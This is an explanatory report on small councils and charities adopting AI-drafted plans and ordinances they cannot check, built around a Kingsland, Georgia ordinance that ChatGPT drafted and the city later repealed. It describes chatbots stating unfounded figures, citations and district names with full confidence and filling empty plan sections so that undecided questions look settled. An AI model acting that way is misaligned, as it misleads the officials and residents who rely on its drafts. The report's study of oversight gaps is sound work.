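# Small Governments and Organizations That Adopt AI-Written Plans They Cannot Check

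## Who cannot check their own documents, and why AI now writes them

Governments, charities and firms make decisions by approving documents. A town council adopts a flood plan, a charity's trustees approve a grant application, and the owner of a small firm signs a safety policy. Large organizations employ planners, lawyers and engineers who can check a draft before anyone signs it, but many small ones have nobody on staff who can. Anyone who works at these small organizations can now get a fluent draft from a chatbot in about a minute.

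The *principal* is the person or body that adopts a document in its own name and has the right to accept or reject it. A *low-capacity principal* lacks the staff, expertise, time or money to check the documents it has to approve. *Meaningful review* is review by someone with the time, knowledge and power to find a serious fault and have it changed. A council can hold a hearing, debate for an hour and vote without meaningful review if nobody in the room could recognize a wrong flood elevation.

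The drafts come from language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. Developers train a model on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word, then train it further to give useful answers. The model writes by predicting one word after another. Likely sentences are often true, but predicting them does not involve checking them against the facts, so false statements, including citations to sources that do not exist, are worded as confidently as true ones. The University of North Carolina's School of Government therefore suggests, in Coates' Canons' *Developing and Updating AI Use Policies* (2026), that local governments require staff to fact-check a model's text before relying on it.

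Looking things up will not catch every fault. In Victoria, Australia, a child protection employee with no AI training used ChatGPT to help write a court report about a child. The employee did not notice that the draft played down signs of danger, according to Reboot Democracy's *From Curiosity to Capability*. Catching that takes someone who knows the case and what such a report should stress.

### What low capacity means in practice

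Whether an organization can check a document depends on the document. A village clerk who can find any error in the water bills may be unable to check a flood model. *Addressing Hazard Mitigation Planning Needs in Low-Capacity Jurisdictions* (Riley, Bertrand and colleagues, 2025) defines low capacity specifically for hazard mitigation planning, in which a local government assesses what floods, tornadoes or ice storms could do to it and chooses actions to limit the damage. The paper calls a community low-capacity if it lacks at least one of four things for that work: the expertise to apply for or manage federal grants, technical expertise such as engineering or mapping, resources, or public and political support.

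Riley and colleagues ran four rounds of focus groups between May 2023 and February 2025. The 31 participants were planners, emergency managers and similar officials in Oklahoma, Arkansas, Texas and Louisiana who regarded their own communities as low-capacity. Together they worked in about 160 cities, towns, counties and parishes, or roughly five each. When they explained why their jurisdiction was low-capacity, eleven cited staffing, and eight of them meant that there was no staff at all. Five cited funding, three a small population, and two a lack of buy-in from residents. One participant did have staff, "but not necessarily people who have the needed knowledge or skillsets." The sample was small and self-selected, and only 17 people took part in the last round. The researchers warn that the findings may not hold even across the four states.

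In *Mapping Rural Local Government Capacity for Climate Resilience Projects*, Smith, Goto and colleagues (2025) report that over 85% of municipalities in the United States have fewer than 10,000 people. Population alone does not determine whether a town can check a plan, so they built a Rural Capacity Index to rank places against each other. By this measure, the Midwest was the region most short of capacity. Places that ranked higher also won more money in competitive federal grants, about 4% more for each 1% rise in percentile rank. This is a correlation, and richer places may win more for several reasons, but it fits what the focus groups described.

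The research group Headwaters Economics publishes the index as an online map, and the method behind Headwaters Economics' *A Rural Capacity Map* shows how loosely anyone can measure capacity at national scale. The index combines twelve indicators in four categories:

- local government staff and expertise, which includes whether the place has a head of planning
- institutional capacity, such as a nearby college or city
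- economic opportunity
- education and engagement, which includes voter turnout and health insurance

Each indicator becomes a number between 0 and 1. The index averages the indicators within each category, multiplies each average by a weight between 1.00 and 1.12, and takes the mean of the four results. Under this formula, having a head of planning carries about 9% of the total weight. Most of the remaining weight goes to indicators that describe the community rather than its government. On this index, 72% of Midwestern communities fall below the national median, compared with 26% in the Northeast. Towns with low scores are more likely to have nobody who can check a technical document, but a low score cannot establish that for any single town. The index also leaves out help from regional bodies, as Headwaters Economics acknowledges.

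An office inside a large government can have the same problem. In Brazil's Federal District, the health department's internal control office produces disciplinary decisions that need legal grounding. The department has no post for a legally trained analyst, so people trained in health commonly do the work. Gomes (2026), in *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, reports that the office handled 1,752 cases in 2023 and that staff worked on days off to clear a batch of cases about to expire.

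### What the documents unlock and bind

An ordinance is a local law that binds landowners, businesses and the town itself until the council repeals it. Kingsland, Georgia, repealed one that had started as a chatbot prompt. A hazard mitigation plan is less binding, but once the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) approves it, the jurisdiction becomes eligible for certain kinds of federal funding. FEMA has itself piloted the use of AI to draft these plans.

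If a funder approves a grant application, the budget, timetable and targets in it become commitments that the applicant has to meet and report on. An invented figure for the number of families served may help a charity win the money and then become a target it cannot meet.

Organizations use compliance documents to show a regulator, insurer or funder that they meet its rules. Examples are a data protection policy, a workplace safety procedure or a report on how a charity spent a grant. Organizations need these documents to keep a license, contract or payment, and whoever signs them vouches that they are true. A safety procedure that describes monthly inspections nobody carries out may leave a firm worse off than a shorter one that matches what its staff do.

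### What AI changes about drafting

Before chatbots, small governments and organizations hired consultants, relied on regional planning organizations or filled in templates for some of their documents, and some copied a neighbor's plan. One participant in the four-state study used the same template for several jurisdictions. Councils have long voted on text that none of their members wrote or fully understood, so AI drafting is better compared with that practice than with an ideal in which an in-house expert writes every page.

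The price of drafting a document has fallen to almost nothing. Gomes designed his training method around the free versions of commercial chatbots because the two Brazilian offices he worked in had no budget for anything else. When a town hired a consultant, somebody had to approve the fee, and therefore had to decide that the town wanted outside help. A free account requires no such decision. *AI Reached Local Governments Before Policy Did* (Silva, Schwanke and Ruff, 2026) reports that AI mostly came into small Pennsylvania governments through individual employees, not through any choice by the institution.

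Drafting has also become much faster than checking. Beth Zimmerman, who runs the three-person charity Pets for Patriots, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that she used to spend multiple days on each grant application (*Nonprofits Are Turning to AI to Save Time and Money*, 2025). That work was slow, but it left at least one person who knew what the application contained. A model can produce a full draft before anyone has thought about its contents, and reading a draft carefully takes about as long as it did before.

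The third change is that there may be no one who can explain the text or take responsibility for it. A council can ask a consultant where a cost estimate came from, refuse to pay, or hire someone else next time. When an employee gets the estimate from an AI model, the employee may know no more about it than the council does. If asked, the model produces a plausible explanation, but it may not describe where the number came from.

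Unlike an AI draft, a template leaves blanks. Participants in the four-state study most often had trouble with the mitigation strategy section, where a community has to decide what it will do. On a template, everyone can see when that section is empty. A language model will fill it with reasonable-looking actions, which hide the fact that the town has not yet decided anything. In a small example from Coates' Canons, ChatGPT answered a request for an AI use policy for a North Carolina local government with a bloated text in 28 sections. It specified which uses to prohibit, which to allow and how risky each one was. A council that adopted it would have settled those questions without discussing them.

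### How many already use it

Surveys measure how many employees use AI, not how many adopted documents it wrote, so they show the scale of the practice only indirectly. Makridis's *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*, which draws on Gallup polling, reports that 43% of American public-sector employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the last quarter of 2025, and 21% used it several times a week or daily. Smart Cities Dive reported that these figures were 17% and 10% in 2023. Only 37% said that their organization had a clear AI strategy. Public-sector use has probably risen since, because Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* tracker found that 53% of all American employees used AI by August 2026, and government workers had been using it at the same rate as private ones. A Google-sponsored survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries found a rate of over 70%, according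 to ITIF's *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (2026), but its mix of countries makes it a poor guide to small American governments.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Workforce* (Young, 2025) reports on a January 2025 survey of 2,000 state and local government employees. A quarter said their workplace used AI for writing, 12% for developing policies, ordinances or programs, and 11% for compliance and regulatory checks. When asked how often staff reviewed AI-generated content, 42% said always or most of the time, and 28% said rarely or never. Schools employed 42% of the respondents, so the results don't describe town halls specifically.

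The most relevant evidence is also the most limited. Silva and colleagues surveyed 35 people, mostly senior staff in Pennsylvania townships and boroughs of 5,000 to 20,000 residents. Two-thirds used generative AI at least monthly, mainly for writing, summarizing and meeting notes. More than a quarter used free personal accounts for work. Most had no policy on generative AI, and half said a lack of staff expertise was the biggest barrier to using it responsibly. In *What Municipalities Really Want*, Croce and Siddiki surveyed 52 municipal leaders in New York State, many from rural towns and villages, and found that many of their governments also used consumer AI tools. Neither sample supports a national estimate, but both make it unlikely that small size has kept governments from using AI.

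Charities appear to be in a similar position. In Britain, 79% of the organizations in the *Charity Digital Skills Report 2026* routinely use AI, and small charities made up 71% of its 807 responses (UK Fundraising, 2026). Only 36% of small charities have an AI policy, and 44% of all charities do nothing to manage AI risks (Civil Society, *Trust issues rise as charities’ AI adoption continues*). *Choosing Your AI Path* (Wong, Brine and colleagues, 2026), an international survey of nonprofits, found that more than half of respondents used AI for summaries, research and administrative work, but only 4% described it as meaningfully embedded across their organization. Of the barriers it lists, the most common was a lack of staff capacity or time to learn, at 34%, compared with 27% for cost.

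### The case for using it

Without an AI draft, many of these bodies would realistically have no document at all. FEMA's maps for March 2022 and January 2025 both show many jurisdictions in the four south-central states with an expired hazard plan or none. Without an approved plan, they cannot apply for some of the money that would reduce hazard damage. Headwaters Economics describes the same problem with grants generally, where the communities most in need may be the least likely to apply, and those that do apply often lose to better-staffed coastal cities. Of the 7,891 communities in the lowest quarter of its capacity ranking, 3,626 are in the more flood-prone half of the country's communities. A mediocre plan could be worth a great deal to one of those places if it helps secure funding for a culvert or a storm shelter.

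There is some evidence that the tools save time. Reboot Democracy notes that Pennsylvania trained 175 state employees to use ChatGPT, and that they reported saving an average of 95 minutes on the days they used it. Community Rebuilders, a Michigan housing charity with about 60 staff, told Wong and colleagues that AI help with administrative tasks, grant applications and communications saved it more than 15 hours a week in campaign season, which it spent calling donors and planning with program staff. In the Brazilian health office, average processing time fell by 18.2% in the year that Gomes introduced his method, and the office reported no AI-related problems. All of this evidence comes from people with a stake in the results. Gomes managed the office, taught the course and signed the report that supplied the office's results. Time savings are also weak evidence that the documents were correct.

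The benefit has limits even if every draft is sound. Competitive grant programs have a fixed amount of money, and well-staffed cities can use the same chatbots, so easier applications may raise the number of bids without changing who wins. A town that does win still needs people to manage the money and build the project. Participants in the four-state study complained that a hazard plan has little impact by itself, and they asked for trained staff, shorter plans and fewer requirements. Headwaters Economics would go further by giving low-scoring communities direct funding instead of competitive grants. Either reform would remove some of the paperwork that small offices now hand to a chatbot. But a town clerk with an application due cannot make these changes, and without an AI draft the town may not apply at all.

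## One ordinance from prompt to repeal: Kingsland, Georgia

Kingsland is a city of about 20,000 people near the Georgia coast. Lee Spell has been its city manager since 2014, running the administration for the elected council. In December 2025 he used ChatGPT to write an ordinance on data centers, the warehouse-sized buildings full of servers that run AI models and other online services. The council passed it in March 2026 and later repealed it. Spell gave his ChatGPT history to Steven Hsieh, a reporter who covers AI, so outsiders can follow nearly every step. Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026) is the main account of the drafting, and city documents and local news supply most of the dates.

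### The prompt and the text behind it

Spell had heard talk of a data center coming to Kingsland, and the city had no building standards for one. He wanted rules on energy, water and the environment, and found a set that planners had proposed in DeKalb County, which includes about a tenth of Atlanta. On December 23, 2025, he gave the text to ChatGPT with the instruction "Rewrite this as a new ordinance for the City of Kingsland, Georgia." ChatGPT produced a draft in less than a minute. Spell was using a free account, which offers fewer models than a paid one.

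Borrowing another government's rules can be sensible, especially if they are finished and tested, but DeKalb's were neither. In the file that DeKalb County (2025) prepared for its November hearings, the planning staff recommended approval, but four of the five community councils that advise on zoning had voted in October to defer the rules, one of them because it had no final draft to review. Two of the councils had voted in August to reject the rules, and one of those thought they regulated data centers too little. DeKalb County (2026) was still revising the text in late January, a month after Spell made his copy. After a year of work with residents, county departments and industry specialists, the county's board voted the rules down on June 23, 2026, according to DeKalb County's *Data Center Text Amendment Update*.

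Kingsland therefore adopted a version of rules that DeKalb County, where they came from, later rejected. An ordinance contains only rules, so someone reading the Kingsland draft would have seen no sign of DeKalb's doubts. In fairness to Spell, DeKalb's slower process took a year and still ended without the standards its planners thought necessary.

### What the ordinance required and what it got wrong

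The council adopted the draft as Ordinance No. 2026-03. News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* describes its main provisions:

- Major data centers could go only in light or heavy industrial zones, and needed a Special Land Use Permit.
- They had to be 500 feet from residential zoning, or 300 feet in some cases, with a 100-foot buffer next to non-industrial land.
- Cooling had to be closed-loop, which means that the system reuses the same water.
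- Developers had to document their water use and submit plans for power, sewers and stormwater.
- The ordinance limited noise by day and night and restricted the testing of generators.

The distances, the buffer and the permit all match DeKalb's November draft. The rules were fairly strict, and a developer would probably have preferred what the city had before, which was no rules for data centers.

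The text borrowed from DeKalb referred to DeKalb's Heavy Industrial district. Kingsland has no district by that name, as Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026) notes in its summary of Hsieh's investigation. The City of Kingsland's *Establishment of Districts* lists a light industrial district and a general industrial one. A court might have read "heavy" as "general," but the ordinance, read literally, kept the largest data centers out of the general industrial district, and a developer or a neighbor could have sued over its meaning. The permit may have had a similar problem, since "Special Land Use Permit" is DeKalb's term and Kingsland's code has its own procedure for "special uses."

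A language model can easily make this mistake. Spell's prompt supplied DeKalb's rules and the name of another city. Without that city's zoning code, a model will tend to keep the district names already in the text.

The ordinance also let the city manager, an appointed official, waive the closed-loop cooling requirement, according to Raw Story. This may have been a deliberate choice. The cooling clause in DeKalb's November draft applied to all equipment and had no such waiver. There are reasons to give a manager some discretion, but the requirement was one of the ordinance's main protections for the water supply, and a council would want to discuss the waiver before agreeing to it.

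Some of the errors that reporters found in Kingsland's water fees belong to a different ordinance, on backflow, which is water running from a customer's pipes back into the public supply. ChatGPT offered to turn a draft into a full ordinance, add a resolution setting fees and write a guide for staff, and Raw Story reports that Spell accepted every offer with a "yes." The city adopted the package within two weeks, almost unchanged. The water superintendent told Hsieh that the $25 registration fee should have been charged once, not yearly. The superintendent also did not recognize another fee, according to *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* (Downing, 2026).

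### Who could have checked before the vote

Spell had DeKalb's text, the new draft and the city's own code, so he could have compared the district names himself or asked a colleague to do it. The City of Kingsland's *Enforcement, Permits, Penalties and Fees* makes a planning director responsible for confirming that finished buildings conform to the zoning ordinance. The city also had planning staff, whose reports on a rezoning request that spring used the correct district names. Comparing the draft with the list of districts would have taken a few minutes and no legal training, but the mistake remained, whether or not anyone checked.

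The city could also have checked the backflow fees. The superintendent was able to tell a reporter what was wrong with them, and could presumably have told Spell before the vote. Kingsland was short of staff, but somebody at city hall already knew enough to check both of these points. It is harder to judge whether the setbacks and noise limits suited Kingsland. That takes an engineer, and a reporter reading chat logs would be unlikely to notice if the numbers were wrong.

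Spell officially submitted the finished text to the council. Before the vote, one member said, "I don't know who put it together, but that's really good work." On March 9, 2026, the council passed the ordinance 3-0, with one member absent. The members kept their formal authority to reject it, although DeKalb's planners and ChatGPT had made most of the choices in the text. Any member could have asked who wrote it, who had compared it with the zoning code and when the public hearing had taken place.

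The council voted on the ordinance without holding a public hearing. Georgia law requires one before a zoning decision, as Transformer reported, and the ordinance decided where the city would allow data centers. This procedural fault would have remained even if ChatGPT had named every district correctly. A better answer might have reminded the city to hold a hearing, but the city would still have had to schedule it, announce it and listen to residents. That reminder was also available in DeKalb County's November file, which has a ticked box for a public hearing on its first page and gives dates for one before the planning commission and another before the county board.

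A hearing might also have exposed the faults in the draft, although residents usually come to talk about noise and water, and few check district names. A hearing would at least have shown the text to people who had not written or submitted it.

### From the rezoning request to the repeal

Eleven days after the vote, Kirk Tovey, a businessman from Jacksonville, Florida, asked the city to rezone land along Interstate 95 for an industrial park that could include data centers. He wanted the city to change about 536 acres within its limits from Forest Transition to Light Industrial and to annex another 146 acres. Light Industrial is a real district in Kingsland, so the mistake about heavy industrial zones did not affect him. The ordinance did not give him permission to build, because he still needed the rezoning and, for a major data center, the special permit.

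Spell learned about the missing hearing in April, at a meeting with Emily Floore of St. Marys Riverkeeper, a river conservation group. Later that day, while working on a follow-up email to her, he told ChatGPT to "reword this without sound like we broke the law." Floore already knew there had been no hearing, so the email could not have hidden it from her. But Spell was asking how to describe what the city had done, and whether it had broken the law was a question for a lawyer.

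Tovey's request became public because the planning board posted the agenda for its May 4 meeting well in advance. Lee (2026) reported it on April 24 in *The Tide*, for The Current GA, a news site covering coastal Georgia. According to documents posted with the agenda, city staff had met the developers twice and agreed that the site was desirable for an industrial park (The Current GA, *Coastal Navigator Kingsland tree farms may sprout data center*, 2026).

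Opposition grew quickly. On May 1 Capt. William Dull, the commander of the nearby Naval Submarine Base Kings Bay, wrote to the mayor and asked the city to postpone the matter. *Florida businessman suspends data center plans in Camden County* (The Current GA, 2026) reports that he was concerned about local aquifers, the electricity supply and damage to ecosystems. The mayor replied on Facebook that the city examined all such requests closely. Tovey withdrew his application on May 4, a few hours before the planning board was due to consider it. *‘We will be back’* (News4JAX, 2026) covers a protest residents held that week.

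Meanwhile, city staff had reviewed the ordinance. The city said in a public notice that the ordinance needed more work, both on how it fit the zoning regulations and on whether the council should have taken other steps before adopting it. In the notice, Spell apologized for an "unintentional procedural oversight." News4JAX reported that the council was due to vote May 11 on suspending the ordinance for 90 days, during which staff would accept no data center applications and the city would gather public comments. The council later rescinded the ordinance, according to Downing.

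AI seems to have played no part in this reaction, since Transformer published its article on November 25, more than six months after the city proposed the suspension. People objected to a data center and to the way the council had passed the rules for one. The review that changed the outcome came after the vote and from outside city hall: from a river group, a local news site, a navy captain and residents. A backflow ordinance is unlikely to attract that much attention, and the mistaken fee in Kingsland's came to light only because a reporter had the chat logs.

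Commissioners in surrounding Camden County also had a draft data center ordinance, but one of them, Cody Smith, considered it rushed and wrote a three-page resolution for a moratorium instead. The commissioners adopted a six-month pause on May 5, leaving out four sections of his text, as The Current GA's *Camden set to vote on data center moratorium amid Kingsland rezone vote* (2026) reports. Smith compared the moratorium to an emergency button and said the county would need to do a lot more. Still, it gave the county time, and the resolution was short enough for a commissioner to write and his colleagues to edit. A similar pause in December might have addressed Spell's worry about a data center arriving before the city had any rules.

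### The manager's defence

Kingsland has a small staff, so Spell often does work that would otherwise fall to an in-house lawyer, a grant writer or a communications officer. He handled Hsieh's questions himself. He told Hsieh that ChatGPT did routine work for him, which gave him time to go out and help manage construction projects. He maintains that the data center ordinance may not have needed a hearing. After the problem became public, he apologized and recommended a moratorium.

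Much of this is persuasive. The ordinance was an attempt to restrict data centers, and without the chatbot Kingsland might have had no rules ready when Tovey applied. Spell's workload explains why he wanted help with drafting. It explains the lack of checking less well, because one call to the water superintendent would probably have corrected the $25 fee. His range of duties also meant that he was in effect reviewing his own work, which he may not have noticed. In a larger city, a lawyer reviewing the manager's draft would be expected to ask about the hearing, but in Kingsland Spell was doing part of the lawyer's job as well as his own.

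### What one official's chat logs can show

In the fall of 2026, Hsieh filed more than 150 public records requests with over 120 local governments, asking for the chatbot sessions that officials had used in writing laws. Some refused, citing legal privilege. Many were still searching when he published, and a handful sent screenshots of a few chats. Spell sent an export of his whole account, with 1,974 sessions between November 2023 and September 2026, or nearly two a day.

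The logs are good evidence of how the drafting went, because they contain the prompts, the replies and the offers that Spell accepted, and a reporter can compare them with the laws the city passed. They also suggest that the data center ordinance was not the only one drafted with ChatGPT. Transformer reports that an ordinance picked at random from the last couple of years of Kingsland's code would probably contain some of ChatGPT's language. But the logs don't show what Spell read on paper, changed in a word processor or discussed with colleagues in person, so they cannot establish how carefully he reviewed a draft.

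The logs also can't be used to judge how common any of this is. Spell may have used ChatGPT more than most officials do, and he was certainly unusual in handing over the logs. An official who sends a reporter everything may be more careful than most, or may never have thought the practice was a problem. The other governments' responses don't settle the matter, because we can't learn what chats contain from a refusal or an unfinished search. We also can't calculate an error rate from the logs, because the faults that reporters described come from two newsworthy ordinances. Mila Gascó-Hernández, who studies local governments' use of AI at the University at Albany, told Hsieh that she sees public employees using AI output without reading it or adapting it to local conditions. Her description fits Kingsland, but it is one expert's impression rather than a count.

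An earlier case, in Porto Alegre, Brazil, involved more secrecy and a simpler law. In 2023 the city council passed one of the first ordinances known to come from an AI model. Ramiro Rosário, the councilman who proposed it, revealed only after it passed that ChatGPT had written it. The law stopped the city from charging residents to replace stolen water meters, a measure any council member could judge without an engineer or a zoning map. In Kingsland, telling the council about ChatGPT might have prompted a closer look, but somebody would still have had to compare the draft with the zoning code and ask about the hearing.

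## Why a body that cannot check still approves

Carelessness may explain part of what happened in Kingsland, but a careful council with little time and no specialists might have voted the same way. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) explain why in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A body can hold formal authority for years while someone else exercises real authority.

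### The model

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal can carry out one project or none. An agent looks into the possible projects and recommends one. At the start neither of them knows what any project would bring, and at least one would do real harm. For a town, the projects are the different ordinances it could pass, the principal is the council, and the agent is whoever writes the draft. The model needs five symbols:

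- B is what the principal gains from the project that suits it best.
- E is the probability that the principal learns what each project would bring. The principal chooses E by deciding how hard to look.
- g(E) is the cost of looking, which rises more and more steeply as E approaches certainty.
- e is the probability that the agent learns what each project would bring.
- α (alpha) is the share of B that the principal can expect from the agent's favorite project. If α is 1, the agent's choice is as good for the principal as its own.

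The principal's expected payoff is

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E).

With probability E the principal knows the options, picks the best one and gets B. Otherwise the principal depends on the agent, who knows the options with probability e and proposes a favorite worth αB to the principal on average. If neither knows the options, they do nothing and gain nothing.

The middle term assumes that an uninformed principal accepts the agent's proposal. The principal could instead reject it and get zero, or choose a different project blindly and risk the harmful one. Accepting is the best choice because the proposal is worth αB, which is more than zero. This is rubber-stamping, which means approving without any review that could have changed the decision. The agent now has real authority, although the principal keeps the formal right to refuse.

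How hard should the principal look? It should keep going until a little more certainty costs as much as it brings, which happens when

B(1 − αe) = g′(E).

Here g′(E) is the added burden of the next small increase in E. The left side is the full benefit minus what the principal would have got anyway by trusting the agent. If the agent becomes more able (a higher e) or its aims move closer to the principal's (a higher α), that difference shrinks and the principal checks less.

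Some invented numbers show how strong this effect can be. Let the cost of checking be BE²/2, which makes the best E equal to 1 − αe, and let every informed proposal be either ideal for the principal or worth nothing to it. With a mediocre agent (e = 0.5, α = 0.6), the principal becomes informed 70% of the time, but with a very good one (e = α = 0.9), only 19% of the time. The principal's payoff rises from about 0.55B to 0.83B. The chance that it approves a worthless proposal also rises, from 6% to 7.3%, because it leaves many more proposals unexamined.

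Anything that makes checking harder has a similar effect. A principal that oversees many agents has less attention for each. One that has to decide quickly makes only a cursory check, or none if it trusts the agent enough. Aghion and Tirole note that company directors and outside members of a thesis jury usually have to approve if they get involved only when the documents arrive. Council members who first see an ordinance in the packet for that week's meeting are in a similar position.

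Adding more people to the decision may not help. If several owners split the benefit equally, each gains only a fraction of B from checking, and one owner's work is wasted if another has already found the answer. With the quadratic cost used above, the group learns less in total than a single owner would, so five council members could together read less of a plan than one mayor would alone.

Aghion and Tirole note an exception in a footnote. If one of the agent's possible proposals would cost the principal money, and the agent can prove which one it is, an uninformed principal can refuse to approve anything until the agent has ruled that one out. The principal does not need to understand the merits of a proposal, but it must be able to recognize the proof. Kingsland's council could have refused to vote until somebody showed it the draft next to the city's list of zoning districts.

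### Where an AI drafter fits badly

In Aghion and Tirole's model, an agent who has learned nothing admits it, because a bad project would hurt the agent too. A recommendation is therefore evidence that the agent has investigated the project. A chatbot asked for a cost estimate will usually supply one even when it has no basis for it. Chatbot answers sometimes include a warning that information is missing, but a council cannot count on getting one.

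The formula changes if the drafter always proposes something, even when it lacks the relevant information. Let D be the average loss from adopting a proposal made without that information. Approving a proposal unread is then worth eαB − (1 − e)D, which can be negative. If e and α are both 0.9, approval is worthwhile unless D is more than about eight times B. If e is only 0.5 and α is still 0.9, approval stops being worthwhile once D exceeds 0.9B. As long as approval is worthwhile, the condition for the right amount of checking becomes B(1 − αe) + (1 − e)D = g′(E), so the principal should check more than the original formula implies. A council used to consultants who say "I can't estimate that without a survey" is likely to check an AI draft too little, because it will assume that somebody had grounds for a confident number.

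In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal also has a reason not to check everything, because subordinates work less hard when the principal is likely to overrule them. Aghion and Tirole even conclude that the best-run firm takes on somewhat more than its managers can oversee. This reason hardly applies to software. A chatbot puts the same work into a draft however closely people read it, so reviewing the draft takes only the reviewer's time.

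The meaning of α also changes. A human agent's favorite project differs from the principal's because the agent wants an easier job or a better career. ChatGPT had no stake in the names of Kingsland's zoning districts, and got one wrong only because it lacked information. The employee who writes the prompt does have interests, such as finishing by Friday, and in a small office that employee is often the agent the theory describes.

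### What an hour of review is worth

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal learns either everything or nothing, but a real reviewer reads for a few hours and catches some of the faults. The following example is closer to a real review, though all its numbers are illustrative.

Suppose a draft may contain one serious error, and a reviewer who reads for h hours catches it with probability 1 − exp(−h/τ), where τ (tau) is the number of hours the reviewer needs for a 63% chance of catching it. Let τ be 20 hours for a generalist, such as a town clerk, and 5 hours for a specialist. In three hours of reading, the generalist has a 14% chance of catching the error and the specialist has a 45% chance.

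Suppose an error would cost the town $50,000 and the reviewer's time costs $60 an hour. At the start of a review, each hour has a probability of about 1/τ of catching an existing error, where τ is 20 hours for the generalist and 5 hours for the specialist. If p is the probability that the draft contains an error, an hour of reading saves about p × $50,000/τ on average. This exceeds $60 only if p is above 2.4% for the generalist or 0.6% for the specialist, so reading a draft with a lower p costs more than it saves. When p is above the threshold, the best length of review is τ × ln(p/threshold).

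| Chance of a serious error | Best review by the generalist | Best review by the specialist |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.5 hours | 14.1 hours |
| 3% | 4.5 hours | 8.0 hours |
| 2% | none | 6.0 hours |
| 0.5% | none | none |

In the first row, the clerk should spend most of a working week on one document, which few clerks can do. In the third row, the drafts are good enough that the clerk should stop reading them, but a specialist would still spend six hours and catch 70% of the errors.

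The formula also implies that a reviewer who stops at the best moment always leaves the same risk, equal to the threshold. The generalist reduces the chance of a serious error from 10% to 2.4% by reading for 28.5 hours. If a better chatbot brings the chance down to 2.4% by itself, the generalist reads nothing, and the town still adopts a serious error in 2.4% of its documents. The whole improvement goes into saving time, which is a real benefit to an overworked office, but residents would see no fewer mistakes until the drafts improved further.

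Price matters as much as skill, because a specialist who works four times as fast as the clerk but charges four times as much, $240 an hour, catches the same amount per dollar. The clerk's threshold also depends on whose losses the town counts. If $40,000 of the $50,000 loss would fall on residents or a neighboring county and the town ignores that part, the threshold rises from 2.4% to 12%.

The smooth curve assumes that reviewers are careful, but experiments on missed errors suggest that in practice they may tire, skim or trust the draft. A much bigger assumption is that the town knows p.

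### Legislatures that borrowed their laws

If this theory is right, bodies with little time and few staff should adopt more text from outsiders, especially outsiders whose aims they share. American state legislatures are a good test because some meet all year and have large staffs, while others meet for a few weeks and have almost no staff.

Hertel-Fernandez (2014), in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, studied the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), where companies and mostly Republican state legislators write bills for the legislators to introduce in their own states. The study combined an internal ALEC scorecard, which listed 231 enactments in 1995, with a survey from the same year in which legislators said how much time they spent on policy, such as studying bills, and on other work, such as campaigning and helping constituents. The analysis covered 49 states because Kentucky's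 legislature did not meet that year.

The statistical model predicted 14 ALEC laws in the state whose legislators spent the smallest share of their time on policy, and about two in the state whose legislators spent the largest share. The median state passed three. Hertel-Fernandez found the same pattern among 1,236 legislators in ten states. Committee chairs and vice-chairs generally have more staff and expertise to draw on. ALEC bills made up a predicted 17% of the legislation sponsored by members who held none of these posts, and 7% of the legislation sponsored by members who held three or more.

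Shared aims also mattered. Among the most conservative legislators, the predicted share was 35% for those without a leadership post and 10% for those with at least three. Among the most liberal, leadership posts made no detectable difference. A shortage of staff therefore led to borrowing mainly where aims were shared (a high α in Aghion and Tirole's terms).

But legislators can misjudge α. Patrick Hope, a Virginia delegate who co-chaired the state's Progressive Caucus, said that some of the caucus's own members had introduced ALEC bills because the bills looked simply pro-business. He said these members lacked staff and had heard only one side, and added, "we don't know what we don't know." In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal knows how far to trust its agent, but a body that cannot read the text closely may not.

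ALEC gave legislators talking points, research help and expert witnesses along with its bills. Jansa, Hansen and Gray (2019) studied copying more generally in *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*. They collected nearly 400 state laws on 12 policies that spread between 1982 and 2014, and found no model bill for half of the policies. They measured copying by counting how often each word appears in two laws and calculating the cosine similarity of the two sets of counts. The score runs from 0, for no words in common, to 100, for the same words in the same proportions. Each law got the score of its closest match among the earlier laws.

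They then compared the scores with an index of legislative professionalism, which combines staff resources, session length and pay. The predicted score was 20.7 points lower for the most professional legislature, California's, than for the least professional, New Hampshire's. On an alternative index, the difference was about 14 points. Indiana's law on leaving newborns at safe places scores 71.2 against the Texas law it resembles. Indiana kept much of the wording but changed the age limit and protected the identity of the person who leaves the child. A gap of about 20 points can therefore reflect substantive changes. When a model bill existed, the score was about nine points higher.

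Staff spending looked like the most important part of the index, but the result was no longer statistically significant under a method with weaker assumptions. Jansa and colleagues treat it as suggestive. Their measure also ignores word order, so adding a "not" would barely change the result.

Both studies support the theory, but they are correlational, and states with professional legislatures differ from the others in many ways. The ALEC figures cover one year and one organization, although Hertel-Fernandez matched nearly all of the listed bills to actual legislation in the ten states checked. Most importantly, both studies measure whose text became law, and a legislator can read a bill closely and still copy it. Some legislators in Missouri clearly did not read closely enough, because the legislature passed a bill that cited the wrong federal statute, an error copied from an ALEC model,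 and the governor vetoed it.

### Software, where drafting also outran review

Programmers have an approval rule much like a council's. A developer proposes a change, called a pull request, and a colleague normally reviews it before it goes into the product. Companies keep records of every step, so researchers can see what happened to review when AI made proposals easy to produce.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of completed changes per engineer within a year. The company reached the target in the tenth month. By then it was handling 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025 with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load per reviewer had doubled.

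Reviewers' attention did not increase as proposed changes multiplied, and they approved much of the additional work without comment. The typical reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

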